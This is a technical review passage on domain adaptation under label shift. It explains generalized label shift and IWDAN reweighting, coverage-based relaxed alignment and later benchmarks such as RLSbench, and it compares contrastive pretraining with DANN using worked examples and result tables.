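*Class-imbalanced Domain Adaptation* (2019) tested adaptation in the opposite direction, from USPS to MNIST, and increased the label shift in steps of 20%, from balanced classes in both domains to a severe mismatch. Earlier adaptation methods again lost accuracy as the shift grew. Plots of their features showed that some methods left the domains unaligned, while others matched target images with source images of a different digit.

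## Two repairs: reweighting the classes, or asking only for coverage

The error floor under label shift exists because aligned features make a shared classifier predict the same class proportions in both domains. Two well-known methods can remove it. Tachet des Combes and colleagues reweight the source classes to match the target's proportions before the domain classifier compares the two domains. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* does not reweight the classes and requires only that target features fall where source features also occur.

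### Matching the features class by class

Tachet des Combes and colleagues call their condition *generalized label shift*:

P_S(Z | Y = y) = P_T(Z | Y = y) for every class y

Dogs must have the same distribution of features in the source and target, and so must cats, but the share of dogs may differ. Ordinary label shift is the special case in which Z is the input itself. That case is rare because a computer-rendered dog and a photographed dog are different images, but an encoder may find features that they share, such as outlines.

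A perfect classifier satisfies this condition, even though plain alignment penalises it. If the only feature is the correct label, every photograph of a dog has the feature "dog" in both domains, no matter how common dogs are in each.

With two classes the conflict is easy to derive. If the class-conditional distributions match, then

P_S(Z) − P_T(Z) = (ρ_S − ρ_T) · ( P(Z | Y = 1) − P(Z | Y = 0) )

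When the proportions differ, the left side is zero only if cats and dogs have identically distributed features, which would make the features useless for telling them apart. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) describes the two kinds of invariance as mutually exclusive under label shift.

Constant features satisfy generalized label shift too, so a guarantee also needs a term for accuracy. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that, under generalized label shift, any classifier on the features satisfies

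ε_S + ε_T ≤ 2 · (the highest error rate on any one class in the source)

The classifier's only input is Z, and within each class Z has the same distribution in both domains. Its error rate on dogs is therefore the same in both domains, as is its error rate on cats. Each domain's error is a weighted average of these per-class rates, so neither can exceed the largest. If a classifier misses 10% of dogs and 20% of cats, its source error is 15% and its target error 17.5%, and their sum of 32.5% is below the bound of 40%.

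Unlike λ*, the right-hand side requires labels only from the source. But it relies on the assumption of generalized label shift, which nobody can check without target labels. In the interval example, flipping the target satisfies this assumption and sliding it does not, although the unlabelled features look the same in both cases.

### Estimating the class proportions

Let w_y be the share of class y in the target divided by its share in the source, which gives 0.5 for dogs and 1.5 for cats. If generalized label shift holds, weighting each source example by its class's w_y gives the source features the same distribution as the target features. If the weights are known, an encoder can be trained toward this match without target labels.

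To estimate the weights w, Tachet des Combes and colleagues adapt a technique that Lipton, Wang and Smola proposed in 2018 for ordinary label shift. Let C be the source confusion matrix, where each entry is the share of source examples with a given predicted and true class. Let μ be the vector of predicted class shares on the target. Within each class, the classifier makes each mistake at the same rate in both domains, so μ = Cw and w = C⁻¹μ.

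Take the classifier above, which misses 10% of dogs and 20% of cats. On the balanced source, its confusion matrix is:

| | True dog | True cat |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted dog | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Predicted cat | 0.05 | 0.40 |

On the target, it predicts "dog" for 90% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which is 0.225 + 0.15 = 37.5% of all photographs. The designer sees only this total, and solves

- 0.45 w_dog + 0.10 w_cat = 0.375
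- 0.05 w_dog + 0.40 w_cat = 0.625

The solution is w_dog = 0.5 and w_cat = 1.5, which are the true weights. Treating the predictions as correct would have given 0.75 and 1.25.

Inverting C is unstable when the classifier is weak or the sample is small, because the columns of C are then nearly proportional and small errors in μ produce large errors in w. The method instead solves a quadratic program that minimises ½‖μ − Cw‖² over non-negative weights that make the implied target proportions sum to one. Even with 65 classes this adds negligible computation, since it happens at most once per pass over the data.

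The estimate assumes that the classifier makes each kind of mistake at the same rate on the target as on the source, because the confusion matrix is measured on the source. Suppose the target's dogs look unusual, and the classifier recognises half of them instead of 90%. It then predicts "dog" for 27.5% of the target, and the equations give w_dog = 0.21, which implies that about 11% of the target photographs show dogs, when the true share is 25%.

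Matching the reweighted distributions does not by itself restore generalized label shift. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that it does under a *clustering condition*, which requires the feature space to divide into one region per class that contains all of that class's examples from both domains. This is a strong requirement because, as the paper acknowledges, a classifier that predicts each region's class would already be perfect in both domains. A companion theorem uses the source and target errors of some classifier instead of the regions, so it also depends on target labels.

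### The training procedure

The reweighted version of DANN is called IWDAN, for importance-weighted domain adversarial network. Training starts with every weight equal to 1, which is the same as ordinary DANN, and then repeats these steps.

1. Train for one pass over the data as in DANN, but multiply each source example's term in the domain loss by the weight of its class. Target examples keep a weight of 1.
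2. During the pass, accumulate the classifier's predictions on source and target examples into estimates of C and μ.
3. Solve the quadratic program, and replace the weights with the average of the old weights and the solution.

The label loss changes as well, dividing each source example's loss by the frequency of its class so that rare classes count as much as common ones. This follows from the theorem above, whose bound depends on the worst class.

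With the correct weights, dogs make up a quarter of the reweighted source, as they do in the target. A domain classifier given only the correct label can then do no better than chance, so DANN no longer penalizes the correct solution.

### Results, and an ablation that isolates the cause

Tachet des Combes and colleagues tested IWDAN on MNIST and USPS digits and on three object-image datasets. VisDA has 12 classes, with rendered 3D models as the source and real images as the target. Office-31 has 31 classes of office objects from three image sources, and Office-Home has 65 classes in four visual styles. Because the classes are fairly balanced in the original data, they also created thinned versions that keep only 30% of the source images from the first half of the classes.

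| Dataset | Source | Source-only | DANN | IWDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | original | 77.17% | 93.15% | 94.90% |
| Digits | thinned | 75.67% | 83.24% | 92.54% |
| VisDA | original | 48.39% | 61.88% | 63.52% |
| VisDA | thinned | 49.02% | 52.85% | 60.18% |
| Office-31 | original | 77.81% | 82.74% | 83.90% |
| Office-31 | thinned | 75.72% | 76.17% | 82.60% |
| Office-Home | original | 56.39% | 59.62% | 62.27% |
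| Office-Home | thinned | 51.34% | 51.83% | 57.61% |

Thinning barely affects source-only training except on Office-Home, but it removes most of DANN's benefit. On both Office datasets, DANN's lead over source-only training shrinks to about half a point. IWDAN keeps a lead of 6 to 17 points on the thinned data. On the 100 digit tasks with randomly varied proportions, IWDAN beat DANN every time, by 6.55 points on average. The reweighted version of CDAN gained less, 2.25 points on average, and beat CDAN on 94 of the 100 tasks.

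Each score is the model's best test accuracy at the end of any epoch, averaged over five runs. A user without target labels could not pick that epoch, so every number in the table is optimistic. The researchers chose this measure to be fair to the baselines, because DANN's accuracy declines as training goes on. Scores from the final epoch would probably have made the gap larger.

The paper also separates the two changes to the losses. For this test, the weights are the true ones.

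| Method | Original digits | Thinned digits |
|---|---|---|
| DANN | 93.15% | 83.24% |
| DANN with reweighted label loss | 93.27% | 84.52% |
| DANN with reweighted domain loss | 95.31% | 94.41% |
| Both | 95.27% | 94.46% |

This is the best causal evidence that aligning domains with different class proportions causes the harm. Earlier experiments also varied the amount of data or the network, but here the images, network and training settings stay the same, as does the label loss in the third row. The only difference from DANN is how much each source class counts when the domain classifier compares the domains, and this changes the result by 11 points. If small samples or unstable adversarial training had caused DANN's drop in performance, correcting the proportions should not have reversed it.

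Reweighting the domain loss alone still gives 92.48% when the weights are learnt during training, which suggests that the gain doesn't depend on being given the target's class proportions, which the true weights reveal. A run with deliberately wrong weights of similar size would strengthen this evidence.

The confusion matrices show the same mechanism. In one run from thinned USPS to MNIST, the digits 0 to 4 were rare in the source and common in the target. DANN classified 26% of the target's 3s as 5s, 18% of its 4s as 9s and 16% of its 1s as 8s. It moved the target's surplus of these digits into the regions of digits that were common in the source. IWDAN raised accuracy on the 3s from 63% to 88%, on the 4s from 78% to 97% and on the 1s from 71% to 98%.

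DANN's overall accuracy in this run was 86.7%. The true weights imply that the label distributions differ by about 21 points in total variation, so perfect alignment would cap accuracy at about 79%. The features must therefore have been only partly aligned at that epoch, but the damage was already visible.

### Weights that settle on the wrong values

In the same run, IWDAN did worse than DANN on one digit, 7. Accuracy fell from 94% to 82%, and IWDAN misclassified 11% of 7s as 9s. It estimated the weight for 7 as 0.55 instead of the true 0.70, and the weight for 9 as 0.78 instead of 0.66, so the domain loss pushed the encoder to produce fewer 7s and more 9s than the target contains. With the true weights, accuracy on 7s was 93%.

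Further training may not correct such errors. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that if the source error is zero and the target matches the source reweighted by some weights, the estimation step returns those weights, even if they are wrong. In DANN's solution for the cats and dogs, for example, the features are aligned with both weights equal to 1 and the classifier predicts "dog" for half of the target, so the estimate is again 1 for both classes. IWDAN starts with these weights, so it depends on the estimates moving away from 1 before the features are fully aligned.

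The paper shows that if the source error is zero and a class's predicted share of the target lies between its true share and the share implied by the current weights, the next estimate for that class is at least as close to the truth as the current one. This held for most classes in the experiments, but not for all of them early in training. The researchers write that they do not fully understand how the weights evolve.

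Wu, Winston and colleagues had already made a similar objection to earlier reweighting schemes, that a scheme that takes its weights from the classifier's predictions needs a good classifier to begin with. IWDAN reduces this circularity by correcting for the classifier's errors that it can measure on the source. Relaxed alignment avoids it because it has no class weights to estimate.

### Asking only for coverage

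Wu, Winston and colleagues start from the density gap in their exact formula for the target error. A perfect source classifier makes this gap zero without any alignment, provided the source has data wherever the target does. More generally,

density gap ≤ ( max over z of p_T(z)/p_S(z) − 1 ) · ε_S

With a source error of 1% and a density ratio that never exceeds 3, the density gap is at most 2%. The repair therefore replaces equality of the two distributions with a limit on the ratio:

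p_T(z) / p_S(z) ≤ 1 + β for every z

Setting β = 0 gives plain alignment, because two densities that both integrate to 1 must be equal if one never exceeds the other. A larger β allows the target to be denser than the source in some places and sparser in others. The source may then have features that never occur in the target, such as those of digits missing there, but every target feature must still occur in the source.

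The required β depends on the label shift. In the Gaussian example, a classifier that is right in both domains predicts "positive" in a region that holds 50% of the source and 90% of the target. The average density ratio in that region is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so the ratio must reach 1.8 somewhere, and β must be at least 0.8. In general, the smallest workable value of 1 + β is the larger of ρ_T/ρ_S and (1 − ρ_T)/(1 − ρ_S). The paper constructs features that attain this minimum by stretching or squeezing each target class evenly over the region of the same source class. The cats-and-dogs example needs β = 0.5, and a target missing half of the ten digits needs β = 1.

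A β below this value lowers the minimum target error but doesn't bring it to zero. A classifier that is perfect on the source can predict "positive" for at most 0.5 × (1 + β) of the Gaussian target. At β = 0.5 that is 75%. Since 90% of the target is positive, the target error is at least 15%, compared with at least 40% at β = 0.

### When coverage guarantees a low target error

Limiting the ratio controls the density gap but not the error-rate gap. To control the error-rate gap, Wu, Winston and colleagues add an assumption about the inputs, called *connectedness*. It depends on L, the largest factor by which the encoder can stretch the distance between two inputs, and Δ, the distance in feature space between the regions that hold the two source classes.

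The assumption is that a chain of target inputs connects nearly every target input to one that has the same label and that the source also covers. Each step in the chain must be shorter than Δ/L, so that the encoder moves the features by less than Δ. If the features of the whole chain lie in the regions of the two source classes, the chain can't jump from one region to the other. The first input therefore lands in the same region as the last, which is the region of the correct class.

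Real data satisfy these conditions only approximately, so the theorem includes a term for each kind of exception:

ε_T ≤ (1 + β) ε_S + 3δ₁ + 2(1 + β) δ₂ + δ₃

- δ₁ is the share of the target whose features break the ratio limit.
- δ₂ is the share of the source that lies outside the two separated regions.
- δ₃ is the share of the target without a suitable chain.

With β = 1, a source error of 1%, δ₁ = 2%, δ₂ = 1% and δ₃ = 5%, the target error is at most 2 + 6 + 4 + 5 = 17%. We can measure δ₁ and δ₂ without target labels. We can't measure δ₃ without them, but it is a property of the data, whereas λ* changes with every representation.

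In the paper's example, the source contains small and medium-sized cats and dogs, and the target contains medium-sized and large ones. Large dogs connect to medium-sized dogs, which the source covers. The connectedness assumption fails when the domains share no inputs, as with plain digits and digits on coloured backgrounds, where δ₃ is 100% and the bound is useless. DANN still adapts well between those two, so connectedness is sufficient but not necessary. Wu, Winston and colleagues acknowledge that disjoint domains need a different analysis.

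The bound also favours smooth encoders. An encoder that stretches distances more makes Δ/L smaller, so fewer target inputs have a chain with short enough steps. This fits the paper's finding that the failed runs of one method had larger encoder weights.

### Training for coverage

The paper proposes several distances that are zero exactly when the ratio limit holds, and the easiest to implement is a small change to DANN. It rests on the fact that p_T/p_S stays below 1 + β exactly when one can turn the source distribution into the target distribution by discarding some of it and keeping a fraction 1/(1 + β). For each batch:

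1. Use the domain classifier to score how much each source feature resembles the target.
2. Keep the highest-scoring fraction 1/(1 + β) of the source features and ignore the rest.
3. Compute DANN's domain loss on the kept source features and all the target features.

In the cats-and-dogs example with β = 0.5, the procedure keeps two thirds of the source. If the features separate the two classes, the cats look more target-like because cats are more common in the target. The procedure then keeps all the cats and a third of the dogs, so dogs make up a quarter of the kept examples, as in the target. Sorting has reweighted the classes without using the source labels or an estimate of the target's proportions. Wu, Winston and colleagues note that sorting within small batches is not justified in principle, though it worked well in their experiments.

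A second version instead caps the probability that the domain classifier can assign to "source" at 1/(2 + β). Wherever the ratio limit holds, the best classifier without the cap would assign at least that probability, so the best capped classifier outputs the cap. If the limit holds everywhere, the output is constant and gives the encoder no signal to change.

On the Gaussian clusters, DANN had averaged 59.1% accuracy and source-only training 89.4%. The relaxed methods usually reached almost perfect accuracy when β was large enough.

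| Method | β = 0.5 | β = 2 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Capped domain classifier | 66.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Relaxed Wasserstein, softplus output | 45.7% | 66.4% | 99.9% |
| Relaxed Wasserstein, ReLU output | 97.6% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Wasserstein with sorting | 79.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The small values of β that the paper blames for the failures are only part of the explanation. The value β = 0.5 is below the required 0.8, and features that satisfy the ratio limit at that value can reach at most 85% accuracy. Sorting reached 99.9% and one of the Wasserstein versions 97.6%, so their features can't have satisfied the limit. Training must have ended without fully meeting its objective, which improved accuracy. The softplus version also failed in some runs at β = 2, where the objective allows a perfect solution.

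The results on MNIST and USPS are more mixed. The table covers sorting and the capped classifier at the smallest and largest β tested in the paper.

| Source and target | Digits in target | Source-only | DANN | Sorting, β = 1 | Sorting, β = 4 | Capped, β = 1 | Capped, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | 0 to 4 | 74.3% | 50.0% | 71.6% | 81.0% | 71.6% | 75.9% |
| MNIST to USPS | 5 to 9 | 59.5% | 28.2% | 49.1% | 60.8% | 67.5% | 64.4% |
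| MNIST to USPS | all | 66.7% | 78.5% | 81.0% | 82.0% | 73.7% | 72.3% |
| USPS to MNIST | 0 to 4 | 69.4% | 57.6% | 68.2% | 83.5% | 80.4% | 77.6% |
| USPS to MNIST | 5 to 9 | 30.3% | 37.1% | 45.4% | 41.1% | 40.1% | 34.7% |
| USPS to MNIST | all | 49.4% | 81.9% | 78.8% | 75.6% | 75.4% | 58.5% |

With half of the digits missing, β = 1 is the smallest value that permits a perfect classifier. At that value, sorting beats DANN in all four cases but beats source-only training in only one, so it mostly undoes DANN's damage. At β = 4 it beats source-only training in all four, though by only one point on the digits 5 to 9 in USPS.

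A loose limit lowers accuracy when the class proportions already match. From USPS to MNIST with all ten digits, the capped classifier's accuracy drops from 75.4% at β = 1 to 58.5% at β = 4, while DANN reaches 81.9%. A high β requires so little alignment that the method moves back towards source-only training. Choosing β well requires a rough idea of the target's class proportions, though the method was meant to work without one.

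### Coverage as a density threshold

Johansson and colleagues reached a similar requirement in the same year. They call the coverage gap in their bound the *support sufficiency divergence*. It counts how much the target exceeds the source only where the source density is below a chosen threshold.

They illustrate their divergence with two pairs of distributions on a line. In the first pair, the source covers the whole target, but the shapes differ. In the second, part of the target lies outside the source. With a threshold of 0.2, the divergence is 0 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second. The *maximum mean discrepancy*, a popular distance that alignment methods minimise, is larger for the first pair, even though source labels are enough to learn the right rule there.

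Both measures ignore differences in density where the source has plenty of data, but they define "plenty" differently. Rescaling the features leaves the ratio p_T/p_S unchanged but can move the source density across a fixed threshold. In Wu, Winston and colleagues' construction, the source is uniform on an interval of length 1 and the target has 90% of its mass on the positive half. The source density is 1 everywhere, above the threshold of 0.2, so the divergence is 0. If the encoder multiplies all its outputs by 10, no classifier's error changes, but the source density falls to 0.1, below the threshold, and the divergence becomes the target's excess on the positive half, 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

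Johansson and colleagues suggest a smooth version of their divergence for training, but their experiments don't test it. The smooth version also requires estimates of the densities, which are hard to obtain for features with hundreds of dimensions. DANN-style methods need only the ratio of the densities, which a domain classifier estimates directly. Johansson and colleagues' bound does include an explicit term, η, for the excess information loss, which coverage can't control.

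### Neither repair rules out swapped classes

Suppose an encoder maps target dogs to the region of source cats and target cats to the region of source dogs. The source error is still zero. The classifier predicts "dog" for 75% of the target, so IWDAN estimates weights of 1.5 for dogs and 0.5 for cats. The reweighted source matches the target exactly. The target error is 100%, but the label loss and the domain loss are the same as for the correct solution, and the weights are stable.

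IWDAN's theory does not apply here, because swapping the classes violates both generalized label shift and the clustering condition, but the training procedure only compares the overall distributions. Knowing the true class proportions would help in this example, because the swap would put 75% of the target where the correctly reweighted source has only 25% of its mass. It would not help if the target's classes were equally common, as in the interval example.

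Relaxed alignment has the same problem. The swapped features have a density ratio of 1.5 among the source's dogs, which β = 0.5 allows, and any smaller β would exclude the correct solution. Connectedness would exclude the swap, but it is an assumption about the data that the training objective does not enforce. Wu, Winston and colleagues write that the problem affects every domain-adversarial method they know of, and that guaranteeing the right alignment is an open question.

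Both repairs allow a solution that plain alignment rules out, in which every target photograph lands among the source's dogs and the target error is 75%. IWDAN can match this placement with weights of 2 for dogs and 0 for cats, and relaxed alignment permits it for any β of at least 1. Plain alignment requires half of the target to land among the cats. Loosening that requirement removes the floor on target error, but it also allows more wrong solutions to satisfy the objective.

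### Later work on both repairs

Some later methods estimate the target proportions differently. MARS, from *Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift* (2020), allows both the label proportions and the class-conditional distributions to change. It estimates the proportions by treating the target as a mixture, then assigns the parts of the mixture to source classes by optimal matching. The matching can swap classes, since it is correct only if each target class resembles its own source class more than the others.

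Conditioning on the class usually means guessing the class of each target example. *Contrastive Conditional Alignment based on Label Shift Calibration for Imbalanced Domain Adaptation* (2024) warns that these guesses, called pseudo-labels, can have miscalibrated probabilities, which causes errors to build up during training. *Towards Conditional Feature Alignment for Cross-Domain Counting* (2025) extends class-conditional alignment to counting objects in images. Crowded and sparse scenes should have different features, so the method tries to preserve the difference in density between the domains. Its analysis includes an error rate for the pseudo-labels. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) extends the theory of generalized label shift from finite sets of classes to general label spaces.

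In graph data, adding edges between source and target nodes can also help match the classes across domains. *Bridging Source and Target Domains via Link Prediction for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) tests this on synthetic graphs with two classes of node, whose proportions differ between the source and the target. Adversarial alignment left the classes mismatched, and adding edges reduced the mismatch because a graph network computes each node's features partly from those of its neighbours.

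Class-conditional alignment also leaves open how the classifier should account for class proportions, a question that *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* raises. Even if every class has identically distributed features in both domains, the best prediction for an ambiguous example, like the email containing "invoice" in the introduction, depends on how common the classes are. IWDAN estimates the class proportions but uses them only in the domain loss. Its label loss treats all classes equally, which protects the worst class but does not minimise the target error.

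For the second repair, Tong, Garipov and colleagues (2022) removed the choice of β in *Adversarial Support Alignment*. Their method requires only that the two domains occupy the same region of feature space, whatever their densities, which they describe as the limit of increasingly tolerant alignment. They prove that some domain classifiers, including DANN's, preserve differences in support in their one-dimensional output, so the method can compare the domains there instead of in the full feature space. Their divergence is symmetric, unlike Wu, Winston and colleagues' limit, so it also penalises source features that never occur in the target, such as those of missing digits.

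*CASUAL* (2023) applies support alignment within each class, using predicted classes for the target. It also compares both kinds of method as label shift increases, where a smaller α means a larger shift.

| Method | No shift | α = 10 | α = 3 | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 73.9% | 73.8% | 73.5% | 73.9% | 73.8% |
| DANN | 96.2% | 96.2% | 93.5% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| IWDAN | 97.5% | 97.1% | 90.4% | 81.3% | 73.3% |
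| MARS | 96.8% | 92.6% | 88.5% | 85.3% | 83.5% |
| Sorting (sDANN) | 87.4% | 90.7% | 92.1% | 89.4% | 85.2% |
| ASA | 94.1% | 93.7% | 94.1% | 90.8% | 84.7% |
| CASUAL | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.2% | 96.7% | 88.3% |

DANN's accuracy falls by 24 points from no shift to the largest shift, where it does slightly worse than no adaptation. IWDAN does little better than DANN and trails it at α = 3 and α = 1, whereas it beat DANN on all 100 digit tasks. The problem is probably IWDAN's weights. MARS also corrects the class proportions, but with a different estimator, and it beats IWDAN by 10 points at the largest shift, though it trails at α = 10 and α = 3.

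Sorting shows the opposite pattern. With no shift, it is the worst of the adaptation methods in the table, 9 points below DANN, but it ranks third among them at α = 1 and second at α = 0.5. CASUAL has the highest accuracy in every column, so conditioning on the class seems to recover most of the accuracy that loose alignment loses. CASUAL still depends on the predicted classes of target examples. If the encoder swapped two classes, the predictions would be swapped too, and the supports would still match.

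## Large benchmarks with shifted labels and pretrained models

In the digit experiments, each group of researchers created label shift in its own way and chose its own stopping point. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, instead ran 13 adaptation methods under one protocol on 14 datasets. Eleven contain images, ranging from everyday objects to satellite photographs and tumour slides. Two contain income and hospital records, and one contains online comments to be screened for toxicity.

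Garg and colleagues call their setting *relaxed label shift*. The class proportions may change by any amount, but the inputs within each class change only a little, so that for every class y, the distance between P_S(X | Y = y) and P_T(X | Y = y) stays below some small ε. They concede that this limit is hard to check on real data. In practice, they used existing differences between datasets, such as those between product photographs and clip art, and added label shift.

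The datasets provide 56 source-target pairs. The source keeps its original class proportions, while the target gets random proportions from a Dirichlet distribution centred on its original ones. Smaller values of the distribution's parameter α give larger shifts. Four values of α plus the original proportions, with two seeds each, turn the 56 pairs into 560. The study involved training more than 30,000 models.

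Garg and colleagues' formula for the random proportions lets us calculate the error floor from counting predictions. The middle column below gives the average floor for ten equally common classes under perfect alignment. They plot only the accuracy gap to source-only training at each severity, so the last column describes that gap in words.

| Severity | Average floor on joint error | Uncorrected methods on image data |
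|---|---|---|
| No added shift | 0% | Often better than source-only |
| α = 10 | 35% | Little change |
| α = 3 | 54% | Little change |
| α = 1 | 71% | Worse, often below source-only |
| α = 0.5 | 79% | Below source-only, except Noisy Student |

The floor on target error becomes high well before the methods fail. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a classifier with no source errors on perfectly aligned features could average at most about 52% accuracy across the five severities. DANN averaged 90.9%, against 89.1% for source-only training. Its features must have been far from aligned, so the floor can't have determined its accuracy there.

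### Label shift also hurts methods that don't align

Garg and colleagues found that FixMatch and BN-adapt, like adversarial alignment, do worse than source-only training under severe shift. FixMatch trains on target images using its own confident predictions as labels, while BN-adapt only recomputes a trained network's normalisation statistics on target data. The error floor doesn't apply to these methods, since neither tries to make the two feature distributions equal. Self-training can go wrong because the model's predicted labels carry over the source's class mix, and BN-adapt can go wrong because normalisation statistics depend on which classes are common.

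The table gives the mean accuracy on the eleven image datasets over all severities, including no shift. "Resampling" and "reweighting" are the two corrections explained below.

| Method | Uncorrected | Reweighting | Resampling | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 68.9% | 69.0% | – | – |
| DANN | 70.9% | 71.7% | 71.6% | 71.8% |
| CDAN | 71.4% | 72.0% | 72.1% | 72.3% |
| IWDAN | 70.8% | – | – | – |
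| Importance-weighted CDAN | 71.5% | – | – | – |
| SENTRY | 66.1% | – | – | – |
| FixMatch | 73.4% | 74.1% | 73.7% | 74.1% |

DANN's two-point lead over source-only training comes mostly from two datasets. It gains 16 points on VisDA, where the source images are computer renderings, and 10 on the tumour slides, which come from different hospitals. It loses 9 points on the satellite photographs and does worse than source-only training on five of the eleven datasets.

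IWDAN, its CDAN counterpart and SENTRY were designed for changing class proportions, but under severe shift all three often did worse than source-only training. Garg and colleagues write that importance weighting improves on plain DANN and CDAN, but on image data their averages are almost the same with and without it. IWDAN had clearly beaten DANN in earlier results on digits.

The stopping rule may explain part of the disagreement. RLSbench stops training when accuracy on held-out *source* data peaks, which a real user could do, whereas the digit tests picked the best epoch by target accuracy. When Garg and colleagues chose the stopping point by target accuracy, scores rose by about 2 points on images and 8 on tables, and the gain grew with the severity of the shift. They also cite evidence that weighting examples has little effect on large networks trained for many epochs, while resampling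 them does have an effect.

### Resampling by predicted class, then reweighting the classifier

Garg and colleagues were the first to combine the two corrections and test them widely, though they don't claim to have invented either. The combined procedure works with nearly any adaptation method.

1. Resample the source so that every class is equally common.
2. At the start of each epoch, let the current classifier predict a label for every target example.
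3. Resample the target so that every *predicted* class is equally common.
4. Run one epoch of the adaptation method on the two balanced datasets, then return to step 2.
5. After training, estimate the target's true class proportions.
6. Multiply the classifier's probability for each class by that class's estimated proportion, and rescale the results to sum to one.

The floor equals the difference in class proportions between the two datasets that the domain classifier compares. Resampling (steps 1 to 4) removes this difference when the predictions are accurate, because it balances the classes in both datasets. Aligning them then doesn't push target cats into the region of source dogs.

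Sampling the target equally from each predicted class removes only part of the floor when the predictions are inaccurate. The earlier classifier misses 10% of dogs and 20% of cats. If a quarter of the target photographs show dogs, then dogs make up 60% of the photographs it labels as dogs and 4% of those it labels as cats. A sample with equal numbers of each predicted class contains 32% dogs, so the floor only falls from 25% to 18%. Absent classes are a bigger problem. If a target lacks five of ten classes and 2% of its images are mistaken for the missing ones, those 2% fill half of the balanced sample.

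Reweighting (steps 5 and 6) estimates the class proportions much as IWDAN does, with an added penalty that keeps the estimated weights close to 1 when the data are uninformative. Suppose a balanced classifier gives a photograph a 60% chance of showing a dog. If a quarter of the target photographs show dogs, the adjusted probability is

0.25 × 0.6 ÷ (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4) = 33%

and the prediction changes to "cat". The target now has its own decision threshold, so the proof of the floor, which needs both domains to share a classifier, no longer applies.

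Reweighting can't repair features that alignment has already damaged. In the ranking example, cats in the top half of the ranking are where the source contains only dogs, so the classifier gives them a 100% chance of being dogs, and no positive weight changes that. Resampling keeps such photographs out of that region during training, and reweighting then determines how the ambiguous ones are classified.

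Under large shifts in label proportions, the two corrections together often raised the accuracy of adaptation methods by 2 to 10 points, and they changed it by less than half a point when the proportions didn't shift. The gains are smaller when averaged over all severities. On the satellite photographs, the corrections reduced accuracy. DANN fell from 60.1% to 54.5%, while source-only training reached 69.0%.

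On text and tables, most of the improvement comes from correcting for the class mix rather than from alignment. Reweighting a source-only model raised accuracy on the comments from 86.8% to 89.1%, while DANN with both corrections reached 88.8%. On the income records, the reweighted source-only model reached 80.0%, and the best alignment method with both corrections reached 80.4%. In these cases the designer could skip adaptation and only correct for the class mix.

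### Good transfer from features that separate the domains

RLSbench used networks that are small by current standards, such as ResNet-50 for images and DistilBERT for text. Larger models are now *pretrained* on huge unlabelled or loosely labelled datasets, and one family of pretraining methods transfers well without aligning representations across domains.

*Contrastive pretraining* makes two altered versions of an image, for example by cropping or recolouring it. It trains the encoder to give the two versions similar features and to push apart the features of unrelated images. In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) pretrained an encoder this way on unlabelled source and target images, then fine-tuned it on labelled source images. They measured how separable the domains were by training a classifier to tell source images from target images of the same class.

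| Training | Domain classifier's error, DomainNet | Target accuracy, DomainNet | Domain classifier's error, Living-17 | Target accuracy, Living-17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | – | 37.7% | – | 63.3% |
| DANN | 13.6% | 45.8% | 18.0% | 71.3% |
| Contrastive pretraining | 7.5% | 44.9% | 12.7% | 75.1% |

The domains in DomainNet are photographs, sketches, paintings and clip art, and those in Living-17 are different subtypes of the same animals. The contrastive features separate the domains more clearly than DANN's, but transfer about as well on DomainNet and better on Living-17. The features of CLIP, a model trained on images with their captions, separate the DomainNet domains even more clearly, and a classifier that predicts the domain from them has an error of 4.6%.

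DANN's features aren't aligned either. An error of 13.6% in telling apart two equally large groups means that their distributions differ by at least about 73 points in total variation. If that also holds for whole domains, the floor on error from counting predictions is zero unless the class proportions differ by more than about 73 points. This is consistent with DANN's high accuracy on CIFAR-10.

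Shen and colleagues explain the transfer with an example of four images: a sketch and a photograph of a clock, and a sketch and a photograph of a butterfly. Only the sketches have labels. Altering an image can make it resemble one of the others, since a tight crop can hide what the object is and removing colour can make a photograph look like a sketch. Suppose an altered clock sketch still looks like a clock sketch 70% of the time, like a butterfly sketch 15%, like a clock photograph 10% and like a butterfly photograph 5%, with the same pattern for the other three images.

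The four images allow three independent features, not counting a constant one. The last row gives each feature's strength, which is its eigenvalue in the matrix of probabilities that two images are altered versions of the same original. Contrastive pretraining keeps the strongest features.

| Image | Domain feature | Class feature | Crossed feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock sketch | + | + | + |
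| Butterfly sketch | + | − | − |
| Clock photograph | − | + | − |
| Butterfly photograph | − | − | + |
| Strength | 0.1225 | 0.0900 | 0.0625 |

An encoder that can represent the constant and two other features keeps the domain and class features and drops the crossed one, so the domains remain perfectly separable. The domain feature is the same for all sketches, so a classifier trained on them relies on the class feature and labels both photographs correctly.

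The crossed feature is the counterpart of x₁ in the square. It fits the sketches perfectly and gets both photographs wrong. The class and crossed features are each perfectly aligned, since each takes one positive and one negative value in both domains, so DANN's objective is the same for both. Contrastive pretraining favors the class feature because the alterations are more likely to turn a clock sketch into a clock photograph than into a butterfly photograph. If we swap those two probabilities, the crossed feature's strength rises to 0.09, the class feature's falls to 0.0625, and the classifier gets every photograph wrong.

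The correct answer therefore depends on an assumption about the alterations instead of the assumption that aligned features match the right classes. Shen and colleagues prove a general version for any number of classes. If alterations most often change neither the class nor the domain, and least often change both at once, the target error shrinks towards zero as the number of images grows. Under the same conditions, a linear classifier can tell the domains apart with an error that also shrinks towards zero.

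They then tested whether real images behave like the example. Across the 12 DomainNet pairs, two ratios describing how easily classes and domains blend into each other explained 78% of the variation in target accuracy, after adjusting for how hard each target domain is. A two-parameter fit to 12 points is weak evidence, but an experiment that changed the pretraining data supports the explanation. Pretraining only on the images whose domain was easiest to guess, which connect the domains least, lowered target accuracy by 4 to 16 points compared with random subsets of the same size. They also found that the directions in feature space that encode the class and the domain are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.02.

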